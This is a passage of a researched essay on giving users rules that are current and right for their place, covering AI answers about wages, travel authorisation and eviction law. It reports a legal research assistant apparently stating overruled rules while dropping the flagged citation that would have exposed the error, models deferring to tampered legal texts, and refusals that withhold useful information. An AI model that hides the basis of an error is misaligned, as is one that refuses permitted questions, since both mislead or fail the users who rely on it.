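Most of these problems are easier to solve when someone adds a document to the store than when a user asks a question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) makes the underlying distinction: recency is a preference that can shift a ranking, whereas a rule that another has superseded shouldn't be a candidate at all. To apply this, a store needs at least five facts about each rule. For Seattle's minimum wage, they would be:

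| Field | $20.76 | $21.30 | $22.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | City of Seattle | City of Seattle | City of Seattle |
| Place | Work within the city limits | Work within the city limits | Work within the city limits |
| Effective date | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| End date | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2026 | Not yet known |
| Successor | $21.30 | $22.14 | None yet |

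The system keeps a rule if its place covers the user's case and the date of the case falls between the effective date and the end date. It keeps only the $21.30 rate for work done in early December 2026, and only the $20.76 rate for a payslip from a year earlier. It uses the issuer field to distinguish the city's own rule from a law firm's summary, and can also use it to exclude drafts if the store records whether the issuer has adopted the text.

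Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe a commercial system that works this way on about 73,000 Chinese government documents. It records each document's issuer, dates, region, the people or organisations it covers, and its links to earlier and later versions, and it filters on these fields before ranking. On 200 questions it scored 97.7 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for Google's Gemini File Search, a ready-made service that the researchers used without such filters. When asked about an allowance for new PhD graduates in one Shenzhen district, the Google service gave a fluent answer with citations, but it stated the amount as 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000.

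The developers were testing their own product, and the two systems used different language models and indexes, so the filters may explain only part of the gap. Google's service also scored zero on eight questions because it returned nothing or gave no citation. Those zeros account for up to 4 of the 9.6 points and may be unrelated to outdated rules. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites a larger gain for VersionRAG, another system that tracks versions, which correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

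A strict filter can remove the only correct document because of one wrong date. Wang and colleagues therefore had people review the fields a model had extracted. Their system uses a field to exclude documents only when it is confident in that field, and otherwise uses it only for ranking. If too little evidence passes the filters, the system relaxes them one at a time in a fixed order, and declines to answer if it still can't find enough.

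The successor needs its own field because a document can't include a successor that doesn't exist yet. When a new rule arrives, someone has to update the old rule's record. The two rules' dates may also overlap. In one case from Wang and colleagues' test, a city's 2023 guideline stayed in force until May 2025, and a 2024 document applied after that. A system that retired each document as soon as a newer one appeared would have switched too early.

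Many documents never state an end date. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that stores facts with their dates and leaves a date blank unless the text gives one, because a wrong date does more harm than a missing one. The system treats a fact with no dates as true at all times. That default suits a novel or a history book better than a tax threshold. For rules, a blank end date can mean that the rule is still in force or that nobody has checked, so the store should also record when someone last confirmed the rule with its issuer. If that was before the most recent date on which the rule could have changed, the system should check again before using the rule.

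## Telling the user that an answer may be out of date or local

A system can't always confirm a rule before it answers. The user may have switched web search off, the search may find nothing official, or nobody may have checked the document store since last year. In these cases, the system can only tell the user how far to trust the answer. Even a confirmed answer needs a date and place, because the user may reread it months later or forward it to a colleague in another city.

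### Anthropic's instructions for Claude

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from the German edition of its documentation, it puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of June 2026. It instructs Claude to answer "the way a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" if they were talking to someone on the current date, which Anthropic's software fills in.

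An expert who last checked minimum wages in June 2026 would know that Florida's was scheduled to rise in September, so in December they would give the new rate, $15, rather than the June rate. They would also know that Washington State's rate would change in January, but not by how much, so they could give $17.13 for 2026 and warn that a new rate was coming.

For news, and for facts such as who holds an office, Claude should give the latest information it has, mention that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. If Claude can't verify a specific figure or name, it should say so when giving it. If it has no real basis for an answer, it should say it doesn't know.

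Claude should mention its cutoff only when relevant, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to warn the user "wherever its knowledge could be superseded". Almost every wage rate, tax threshold and treatment guideline could have been superseded, so if Claude followed the second instruction literally, it would add a warning to nearly every answer in those fields. Anthropic also asks for brief caveats, but that doesn't reduce their number.

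The paragraph covers time but not place. A deployer who borrows the wording should add an instruction such as "name the country, state or city whose rule you are giving".

On legal and financial questions, Claude should also note that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. That caveat is about Claude's qualifications, so the user can't tell from it whether the answer is current. In December 2026, the answer "I'm not a lawyer, but Seattle's minimum wage is $20.76" would include the caveat and still be a year out of date.

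### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The more uncertain the model is and the more harm a mistake could do, the more explicit it should be.

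One example concerns the population of Paraguay. The approved answer follows a web search and gives a figure "as of January 8, 2025". The rejected answer gives a smaller figure and attributes it to the 2022 census, but also uses the word "currently". OpenAI comments that this knowledge is probably out of date. If the answer had said that the 2022 census counted that many people, it would have been true, though less useful than the searched answer.

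Another part of the same edition covers questions that don't specify which place the user means. In its example, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The approved answer lists colleges in Rochester, New York, then invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. This follows the approach of stating an assumption, described in the discussion of jurisdiction. The rejected answer only asks which Rochester they mean.

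OpenAI's advice to round uncertain numbers and use words like "about" works badly for legal rules, though it makes sense for the number of species that died out in the last Ice Age. "Around $21" fits both Seattle's 2025 minimum wage ($20.76) and its 2026 minimum wage ($21.30), so a café owner who pays $21 an hour can't tell from it whether that is legal. An exact figure with its year would be safer.

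Under the 2025 edition, models should give information instead of definitive professional advice on legal, medical and financial matters, along with a short disclaimer. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch this default off. The advice on uncertainty is weaker still, because the context of a conversation can override it without an explicit instruction. Only an explicit instruction can override the separate rule against lying, which covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. If a deployer asks for one-line answers, a model following these rules could drop an "I think", but it arguably shouldn't leave out that its figure is from last year.

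OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update of 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. On 29 October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice.

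The October edition also has a new section on context such as memories and past chats. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the model should weigh the benefit of using a memory against the risk that it is out of date. If the situation is unclear, or an action would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. This would help a user who needs to know about tax in Seattle but whose assistant remembers an address in Mumbai.

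These documents describe what the developers want. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

### When a warning is worth giving

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

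The ranking doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −10 and −40 points, and p is the chance that the answer is right. Then

value of a confident answer = 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

value of a hedged answer = 8p − 10(1 − p) = 18p − 10

Answering with a warning is better than not answering when p is above 10/18, or about 56%. Answering without a warning is better still when 50p − 40 is more than 18p − 10, or when p is above about 94%. Between those two values, the model should answer with a warning.

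The chance that a stored fact still holds comes from the constant-rate formula for facts that change on no fixed date, and from the calendar for those that do. If the model's answer was correct when it learned it, the values are:

| Stored answer | Chance it still holds | Confident | Hedged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every four years on average, one month old | 98% | 9.0 | 7.6 | 0 |
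| Changes every four years on average, six months old | 88% | 4.1 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Changes every four years on average, three years old | 47% | −16.4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Seattle's minimum wage for last year | 0% | −40 | −10 | 0 |

The points are invented, but they show how the best choice changes as an answer ages. Higher stakes also change it. If both kinds of wrong answer lose twice as many points, the model should hedge when p is between 71% and 97%, and give no answer when p is below 71%.

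If a user asks for Seattle's minimum wage in December 2026, a model that knows only the 2025 rate has a better option than the silence this ranking implies. It could reply, "Seattle's minimum wage was $20.76 in 2025. It changes every January, and the Seattle Office of Labor Standards can confirm the 2026 rate." Because the reply names the year, it is true and will stay true. It answers a narrower question than the user asked, but it also tells them where to find the current rate. A vague hedge such as "I believe it's $20.76" would still give the wrong figure.

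### How models behave

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they shouldn't answer outright, including questions with outdated or missing information. The researchers concluded that holding back is an unsolved problem and that making models larger helps little. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at holding back on average. A carefully written system prompt helped but didn't fix the underlying weakness.

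These models are now more than a year old, and users asking about rules need something slightly different from abstention. If someone asks for the minimum wage without naming a place, a model can give a definite answer and state its limits, such as "$17.13 in Washington State, unless your city sets a higher rate." A benchmark that measures abstention gives little information about how often models do this.

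Health disclaimers have become much rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models stated that their replies were no substitute for professional medical advice. The share of answers to medical questions with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to just under 1% for 2025 models. For interpretations of medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

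The study counted disclaimers about the model's role, so it doesn't show how many answers named the guideline they relied on or the country it came from. A model could have dropped "I am not a doctor" and started naming the guideline's edition, which would be an improvement for this purpose, or it could have dropped both.

Developers have a commercial reason to remove caveats, because users complain about them. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary "dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and credited user feedback. It also said the update would make answers more accurate and use web results better. If so, some of the caveats may no longer have been needed, but the announcement doesn't include figures for how many useful caveats were also removed.

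An instruction to flag outdated answers also works only if the model recognises them, and studies of staleness give little reason to expect that it will. Deployers will probably get better results by listing the kinds of answer that always need a date, such as rates, thresholds, deadlines and entry requirements, than by asking the model to use its judgement.

### Whether people act on warnings

Some people want a caveat on every answer because an outdated answer otherwise looks the same as a current one, so the user has no reason to check it and may never discover the mistake. Others object that people stop reading a caveat they see repeatedly, and that "Please verify this with a professional" leaves users with the work they came to the assistant to avoid.

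Evidence from hospitals supports the second group. Software for prescribing drugs warns clinicians about possible interactions and allergies. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of these warnings and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Some of those overrides were surely correct, since a doctor may know that a warning doesn't apply to the patient, but people who see many irrelevant warnings learn to dismiss them.

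The same could happen with an assistant. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers are stale. If every answer carries a warning, a user who follows up on all of them makes 19 pointless checks for each useful one. Now suppose the system warns on only 200 answers and catches 63% of the stale ones, as Elbadry and colleagues' probe did when it could flag a fifth of the answers. About 32 of the 200 warnings, or roughly one in six, would be useful. The other 18 stale answers would carry no warning, and users who had learned to take warnings seriously might trust those answers more than they did before.

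The way a model words its uncertainty can affect how much people rely on its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more answers right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

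So people do notice some caveats, at least in an experiment where they have little else to read. But the participants learned only that the engine was unsure, not that an answer was valid for just one year or one country. There seems to be no direct test of whether people who read "this is the 2025 rate for Seattle" look up the 2026 rate. The case for specific statements therefore rests mainly on reasoning. They are true when a general hedge may not be, they appear only where they apply, and they make an answer much quicker to check.

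### A week in Spain

Suppose a British traveller asks an assistant in December 2026 whether they need advance authorisation to spend a week in Spain. The assistant's knowledge ends in June 2026 and it can't search.

British citizens don't need a visa for a short holiday in Spain, but the EU has been preparing a separate requirement called ETIAS (the European Travel Information and Authorisation System). Visitors who don't need a visa would have to apply online and pay a fee before they travel. In 2025, after several postponements, the EU set the launch for the last quarter of 2026. It also planned a transitional period of at least six months, during which people without an authorisation could still enter if they met the other conditions. A model that has learned all this and nothing newer can't tell whether the launch happened on time, so the fair way to judge its answer is by what it could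 have known at the time.

An unqualified answer might be "No. British citizens can visit Spain for up to 90 days without a visa, so you don't need to apply for anything." The first half is right, which makes the second half more convincing. If ETIAS is in force, the traveller has been misinformed. They might still be able to enter Spain on this trip because of the transitional period, but they could rely on the same answer the following winter. If the launch has been delayed, the answer is correct by luck, and the traveller can't tell. An unqualified "yes" could also mislead, by sending someone to apply before applications open. The EU has warned about unofficial websites that offer to handle ETIAS applications, and one of these might charge them a fee.

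A refusal might read, "I can't advise on entry requirements. Please contact the Spanish embassy." It contains no false information about the rules, but it leaves out the most useful information the model has, that a new scheme was due at about this time. It also sends the traveller to a national embassy about an EU-wide scheme. In OpenAI's ranking, this refusal is better than a wrong answer but worse than a hedged right one.

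Many assistants would hedge vaguely, with something like "You probably don't need authorisation, but rules can change, so check official sources before you travel." The traveller could reasonably follow this advice by looking up whether British citizens need a visa for Spain, find that they don't, and still miss ETIAS because the answer never mentioned it. The hedge would also fit a question about Japan or Peru, so it contains almost no information about this trip.

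A specific answer could read: "You don't need a visa for a week in Spain, but you may need an ETIAS, an online travel authorisation. As of June 2026, when my information ends, the EU planned to launch it between October and December. The EU's official ETIAS website should show whether it will be in force on the day you travel. You won't need an ETIAS if you have an Irish passport."

This answer is the best of the four. It states the visa rule without hedging, because that rule is very unlikely to change, and puts the warning on the part that was due to change. It gives the traveller a name to search for, so checking takes about a minute. It also covers the date of travel, since someone who asks in December may be going in April, and the passport, since ETIAS depends on nationality and EU citizens are exempt.

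Its drawbacks are that it's the longest of the four and the traveller still has to do the last step. An assistant with search should do that step itself and reply with a yes or no and the date of the official page.

The specific answer also depends on the model knowing that a change was coming. If a court had suspended an entry rule without notice in September, a model with a June cutoff could not have warned the traveller about it. At best, it could give the rule as of June 2026, say that it applies in Spain and the EU, and name the body that would announce a change. That answer is weaker, but the traveller would still know which months to check.

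### Writing the statement so that it stays attached

A scope statement needs the date on which someone last knew the rule to be in force. The model may mistakenly copy today's date from the system prompt instead. If its knowledge is from June, "As of December 2026, no authorisation is required" wrongly implies that somebody checked in December. For knowledge from training, the date should be no later than the model's reliable cutoff. For a retrieved rule, it should be the date when someone last confirmed the rule with its issuer. If the document store records that date, ordinary software can insert it so that the model can't invent one.

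The model should also give the date and place in the same sentence as the figure, as in "$21.30 an hour in Seattle in 2026." OpenAI allows a qualifier either beside the uncertain part or at the end of the response, but a date at the end is lost when users copy a single line into an email or a spreadsheet.

When the assistant drafts a document for the user to send, it can put the warning in a separate note. A sentence about the model's cutoff would look absurd to a Seattle barista reading an offer letter, so the assistant can tell the café owner above the draft: "I set the wage at $21.30, Seattle's minimum for 2026. If the job starts in January, it has to be higher." If another program reads the output and accepts only a number, a written caveat will break the program or disappear. A deployer can instead define separate fields for the amount, the place, the effective date and the date of the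 last check, and have the program reject any amount that arrives without the other three.

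## Law: the rule in force at the right time and place

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant, "Can my landlord evict me with two months' notice and no reason?" In Great Britain, the answer depends on whether the home is in England, Wales or Scotland. In England, it also depends on when the notice arrived and what the landlord did next. Lawyers have routine checks for questions like this, and many of the errors researchers have found in models' legal answers come from skipping one.

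### What a lawyer checks

Passing a law and bringing it into force are separate steps. The Renters' Rights Act 2025, which bans no-reason evictions of private tenants in England, received royal assent on 27 October 2025. Local councils gained new powers of investigation under it that December, but the eviction ban began only on 1 May 2026. A model that knew the Act had passed but not when the ban began could have told a tenant in January 2026 that these evictions were already illegal.

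The gap between passing a law and bringing it into force can last years. Wales passed its Renting Homes (Wales) Act in January 2016 and brought the main parts into force in December 2022. The Act originally required two months' notice for a no-reason eviction, but the Welsh parliament raised this to six months in 2021. A model that learned the 2016 text would get the notice period wrong.

Lawyers therefore look for point-in-time law, which is the text of a law as it stood on a chosen date. The UK government's legislation.gov.uk shows many Acts both as first passed and as later amended. Even this official text can lag behind the law, and the site displays a notice when its editors haven't yet added recent changes.

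When a law changes, transitional provisions determine which rule covers cases that began before the change. They are easy to miss because they often appear in a schedule at the back of an Act, and news stories about the new rule rarely mention them.

Court decisions need a different check, because a decision binds only some other courts. In the United States, a federal appeals court binds the lower federal courts in its region, called a circuit, and appeals courts in different circuits can interpret the same federal law differently until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement. A state's highest court is the final authority on that state's law. In England, county courts hear most eviction claims, and their rulings bind no other court, so a news report of one tenant's victory may be of little use to the next tenant.

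### The eviction question in three countries

Here is how these checks apply to an ordinary private tenant (and not, for example, a lodger in the landlord's own home) who asks in December 2026:

| Home and notice | Can the landlord evict with two months' notice and no reason? |
|---|---|
| England, notice given before 1 May 2026, court claim begun in time | Yes, if the notice was valid |
| England, notice given before 1 May 2026, no court claim in time | No, the notice has lapsed |
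| England, notice given on or after 1 May 2026 | No, the landlord must prove a legal ground |
| Wales | Usually no, but six months' notice with no reason is enough |
| Scotland, tenancy begun since December 2017 | No, the landlord must prove a legal ground |

The first two rows come from the transitional rules. Before the change, English landlords could use section 21 of the Housing Act 1988, which required two months' notice but no reason. A section 21 notice given before 1 May 2026 kept its effect only if the landlord started a court claim by 31 July, or earlier if the notice's usual six-month life ran out first. An assistant answering a tenant in December therefore needs to know the date of the notice and whether the landlord went to court in time, because the date of the question is of little use on its own.

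A model whose knowledge ends in 2025 will probably still say that a landlord in England can use section 21 to evict a tenant without giving a reason, because section 21 had been in use for more than 35 years and many advice pages explain it. A newer model could make the opposite mistake and tell a tenant with a section 21 notice from March 2026 to ignore it, even though the landlord's claim may already be in court.

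In Wales, a landlord can't give a no-reason notice until the tenant has lived in the home for six months, and a few kinds of tenancy still allow two months' notice. Some Scottish tenancies from before December 2017 follow older rules, and Northern Ireland has its own rules.

### Citators and what they miss

A court that overrules an earlier decision doesn't edit it, so the text of the old judgment doesn't show that it was overruled. To check, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later cases have treated a decision and flags decisions that are no longer good law. The best-known American citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. A red KeyCite flag means that the case is no longer good law on at least one point, though its other points may still stand.

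A citator checks whether a case is still good law, but not whether each statement in it is. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's research assistant. When asked about abortion law, the assistant answered with the "undue burden" test, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned and that carried a positive symbol from Shepard's, LexisNexis's citator. But the passage it relied on only described the older, overruled case that the test came from.

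Westlaw's assistant repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing any case. The researchers suspect it wrote the sentence first, then looked for citations and left out any case with a red flag. If so, omitting the case removed the one clue that would have let a lawyer catch the error. A safer system would drop the sentence along with the citation.

### Commercial tools on questions of time and place

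The question about abortion law was a trial run. The main test covered three research tools sold to lawyers, all of which retrieve documents before answering. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Seventy concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it:

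| Tool | Accurate answers | Hallucinations | Share of hallucinations involving law that didn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 38% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 23% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% | 34% |

The remaining answers were incomplete. The last column covers sources from the wrong jurisdiction or court, the wrong statute, and overruled cases. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all answers that relied on inapplicable law, which was 6% to 8% for each tool, even though Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as the others. Hallucinations were only slightly more common on the questions about time and place than on the rest.

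Some of the mistakes were basic. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Ask Practical Law AI also gave the abandoned abortion test, although all three articles it cited discussed the reversal.

One of the study's grades is now out of date. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. The researchers marked this wrong because the circuit's appeals court had struck down the ban in 2023. On 21 June 2024, about two months after they finished testing the tool, the Supreme Court reversed that decision, which made the answer correct.

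The tests ran between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool before the paper appeared, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products. The kinds of error are a better guide to what to test.

### Surveys of the 50 states

Lawyers often need to compare a rule across every US state. The US Department of Labor publishes such a comparison for unemployment insurance law each year, which takes a team of government lawyers more than six months to produce. In 2025, Emaan Hariri and Daniel Ho turned it into a test called LaborBench. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues put 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench to tools marketed as doing the same work in minutes. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and LexisNexis's answered 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research system that some of the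 same authors helped build, scored 83% but took days.

The researchers checked the 181 cases in which STARA's answer was yes and the official survey's was no. STARA was right in 135 of them, because the government's lawyers had missed the relevant provisions. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not fully check the commercial tools' disputed answers, so those tools' scores shouldn't be compared with the 92%. On three sample questions, however, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 disputed answers were right, so a full check would probably not have raised its score much.

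Of STARA's 46 real errors in this group, two were citations to the wrong state and 44 were errors of reasoning. Many of the reasoning errors involved rules that had expired but were still printed in the state's code. For example, Michigan's code contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and STARA reported it as the state's method. The questions didn't specify whether expired rules counted, which partly explains these errors.

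This causes a problem for document stores that record only one effective date and one end date for each document. The Michigan section would pass any filter on those dates because it is still in force, even though a sentence in it has expired. A store of statutes therefore needs dates for individual provisions, or a step that finds phrases such as "benefit years beginning before" and compares the dates that follow them with the user's date.

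The survey also shows that the current text of a statute may not be enough. California and Washington authorise by law a programme that lets people keep their benefits while they start a business, but neither state runs one. Utah, Oregon and Nevada let claimants limit their search to part-time work, but the rule is in regulations or agency policy, so a search of statutes won't find it.

Asking about fewer states at a time can help. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool 24 questions three states at a time instead of all 50 at once, it changed 12 of its answers, and its accuracy on them rose from 66% to 83%.

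*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar test for housing. Its 6,853 yes-or-no questions cover more than 50 US jurisdictions and come from a database of eviction laws that legally trained researchers and students compiled by hand. A system has to find the right statute among about 1.8 million passages, and the questions share few words with the statutes that answer them. This makes the benchmark a demanding test of whether a system can find the law for the right jurisdiction. However, most of the statutes are from 2021, so it is a poor test of whether a system can find the law now in force. A system that gives the current rule could lose marks where the law has since changed.

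### The same problem in different places

To compare a model's knowledge of the law in different places, *Place Matters* started from people's problems instead of from statutes. The researchers rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, removed anything that revealed the location, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to answer, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers then compared each of the 900 summaries with the actual law:

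| City | Any error in the summary or reference | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The models almost never invented a law (0.5% of answers). More often, they named a real Act but got its contents or section number wrong. Housing was the worst subject, with errors in 79% of the answers about Sydney. The models cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, 32 times and never summarised it correctly. They did much better on Australia's national employment act, with errors in 39% of 33 answers. A likely reason is that people across the country write about the national act, while a state act gets less coverage. If so, the models would do even worse on the law of smaller states and cities, but nobody has run this test on them.

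Some of the errors may have been outdated answers. One model correctly said that a California landlord must return a deposit within 21 days, but it cited paragraph (g)(1) of the section when the rule was in (h)(1). Lawyers had cited (g)(1) for years until an amendment renumbered the section. The study classed this as a minor hallucination, though it seems more accurate to call it an outdated reference.

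The researchers asked each question ten times and found that the more often a model repeated the same answer word for word, the less likely it was to be wrong (rank correlation −0.89). Asking a question repeatedly could therefore help a deployer spot invented law, though it is little help with stale answers.

Newer models do far better when the question names the jurisdiction and offers a choice of answers. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, wrote 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a parent's consent. The easiest task asks for the result in one named jurisdiction. The hardest gives the model a pool of conclusions and asks it to match each jurisdiction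 to the right one:

| Model | One named jurisdiction | All three matched correctly | Citation score when matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 71.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 40.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 27.6% | 25.8% |

The citation score is an F1 score for the laws that the model cites.

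Yang and colleagues conclude that models have learned the rules but mix up which legal system each one belongs to. Llama's results fit that conclusion. On the questions it missed, it still got almost half of the individual matches right, as expected if it was mixing up some of the jurisdictions. But GPT-5.6 got only about 8% right on the questions it missed (assuming the scores for each jurisdiction cover the same questions), whereas a model that swapped two jurisdictions would still get the third right. GPT-5.6 seems to have failed on whole questions at once, which incomplete or badly formatted answers could explain as well as legal confusion could.

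The near-perfect scores in the first column should also be read with some caution. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer and cited matching law. This removed questions on which the models disagreed, which are probably the difficult ones.

To reward answers that are right and properly supported, Yang and colleagues combined the two measures:

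grounded score = average over all questions of (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × citation score

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the single-jurisdiction questions correctly, but its grounded score on them was 46.1%. A lawyer checking its answers would often have started from the wrong statute.

### When the legal text has been altered

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how far models trust a legal text that someone has tampered with. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts in which one changes the effect of the other, for example by extending it, correcting it or repealing it. Some of the repeals are implicit, which means that the newer act replaces the older one without naming it. Models answered from stored knowledge, then with the official texts, and then with texts in which another model had altered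 details such as effective dates, exceptions or the order of precedence between rules:

| Model | No documents | Official texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

When given altered texts, Gemini must have abandoned at least four-fifths of the correct answers it gave unaided, although its instructions allowed it to disregard a text that seemed misleading. It did worst on questions about implicit repeal, where its accuracy fell from 98.8% with the official texts to 4.7% with the altered ones.

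The researchers read this as excessive deference to authority, and note that larger models deferred more. That reading is a little harsh, because a skilfully altered copy of a regulation would mislead a lawyer too. A lawyer can guard against this by fetching the official copy, which the models in this test couldn't do. The result is a good reason for a system to take legislation directly from its official publisher rather than from whatever copy a search turns up. As with the outdated documents discussed earlier, a conflict between the text and the model's unaided answer is also a reason to check.

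### Scoring the authority as well as the answer

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose grading answers with the lawyer's checks. They identify the claims in an answer that could change what the user does, and pair each with the source offered for it. A claim has "legal warrant" if the source exists, supports the claim, applies in the user's jurisdiction, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal force that the answer gives it. A binding judgment, for example, has a different force from a dissent or an agency's web page.

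The paper's main example is someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The rule gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer of 30 days would be wrong, even though it would pass a check that the citation exists and is on topic.

A separate grade covers how the system responds: whether it should have answered, narrowed its answer, asked for a fact, given a warning, corrected a false assumption or declined. This matters most when the jurisdiction is missing. In one of their examples, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim. Plain accuracy scoring can't do much with this question, because no number of days is right everywhere:

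| Answer | Plain accuracy | Legal warrant | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally 30 days | Wrong | Fail | Fail |
| Can't give legal advice about housing | No answer | Pass | Fail |
| Depends on location and notice date; asks for both and offers to explain how to request repairs | No answer | Pass | Pass |

The grade for the response distinguishes the useful reply from the refusal here. Plain accuracy scores them the same, and warrant alone doesn't separate them because a refusal makes no unsupported claim.

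Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the method on 18 answers to six questions. All 18 pass a check for real and relevant sources, but only seven pass the method's grade for the response. The method has a smaller advantage over a plain accuracy check. On the four questions with a definite answer, an up-to-date answer key would pass the same five answers as the response grade. The two methods give different results on the other two questions, one of which is the heating claim. The researchers wrote all 18 answers themselves, so the trial shows that people can apply the labels but not how often real systems would fail.

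The eviction question shows where grading by warrant could add more. Suppose a tenant in Cardiff asks it in December 2026 and the assistant replies, "No. Section 21 ended on 1 May 2026, so your landlord needs a legal reason." A yes-or-no answer key would mark this correct, since two months' notice usually isn't enough in Wales. But the reply relies on English law, and the tenant now believes they can't lose their home without a reason, when six months' notice would be enough. Grading by warrant would catch this. So would checking every statement for accuracy, as Magesh and colleagues did, but only because the reply falsely says the landlord needs a legal reason. If the reply had ended after the date, every statement in it would be true, and only checking whether the cited law applies in Wales would reveal the problem.

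The proposal also weights errors by the harm they could do:

weighted error = total weight of the unsupported claims ÷ total weight of all claims

If an answer gives an unsupported deadline with a weight of 3 and two sound background facts with a weight of 1 each, its error is 3/5, or 60%, although only one of its three claims is wrong. If the answer stated that deadline as settled law, the whole response would also score zero, however helpful the rest was.

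Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that this kind of grading takes 125 to 250 hours of expert work for 250 questions, and they accept that the case for it weakens if it rarely changes which system ranks first. A deployer could start with a few dozen questions in which only the place or the date differs.

For the tenant who names no country, a reply that passes on both grades could begin with the rule that a landlord in England, Wales or Scotland can't force an ordinary private tenant out without an order from a court or tribunal. The model could then ask where the home is, when the notice arrived and whether the landlord has applied for an order.

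## Medicine: revised guidelines and national differences

Medical advice, unlike a statute, rarely changes on a single day, so the best available reference point is a guideline identified by its issuing body and edition. Guidelines differ between countries and change over time.

### How guidelines are issued, graded and revised

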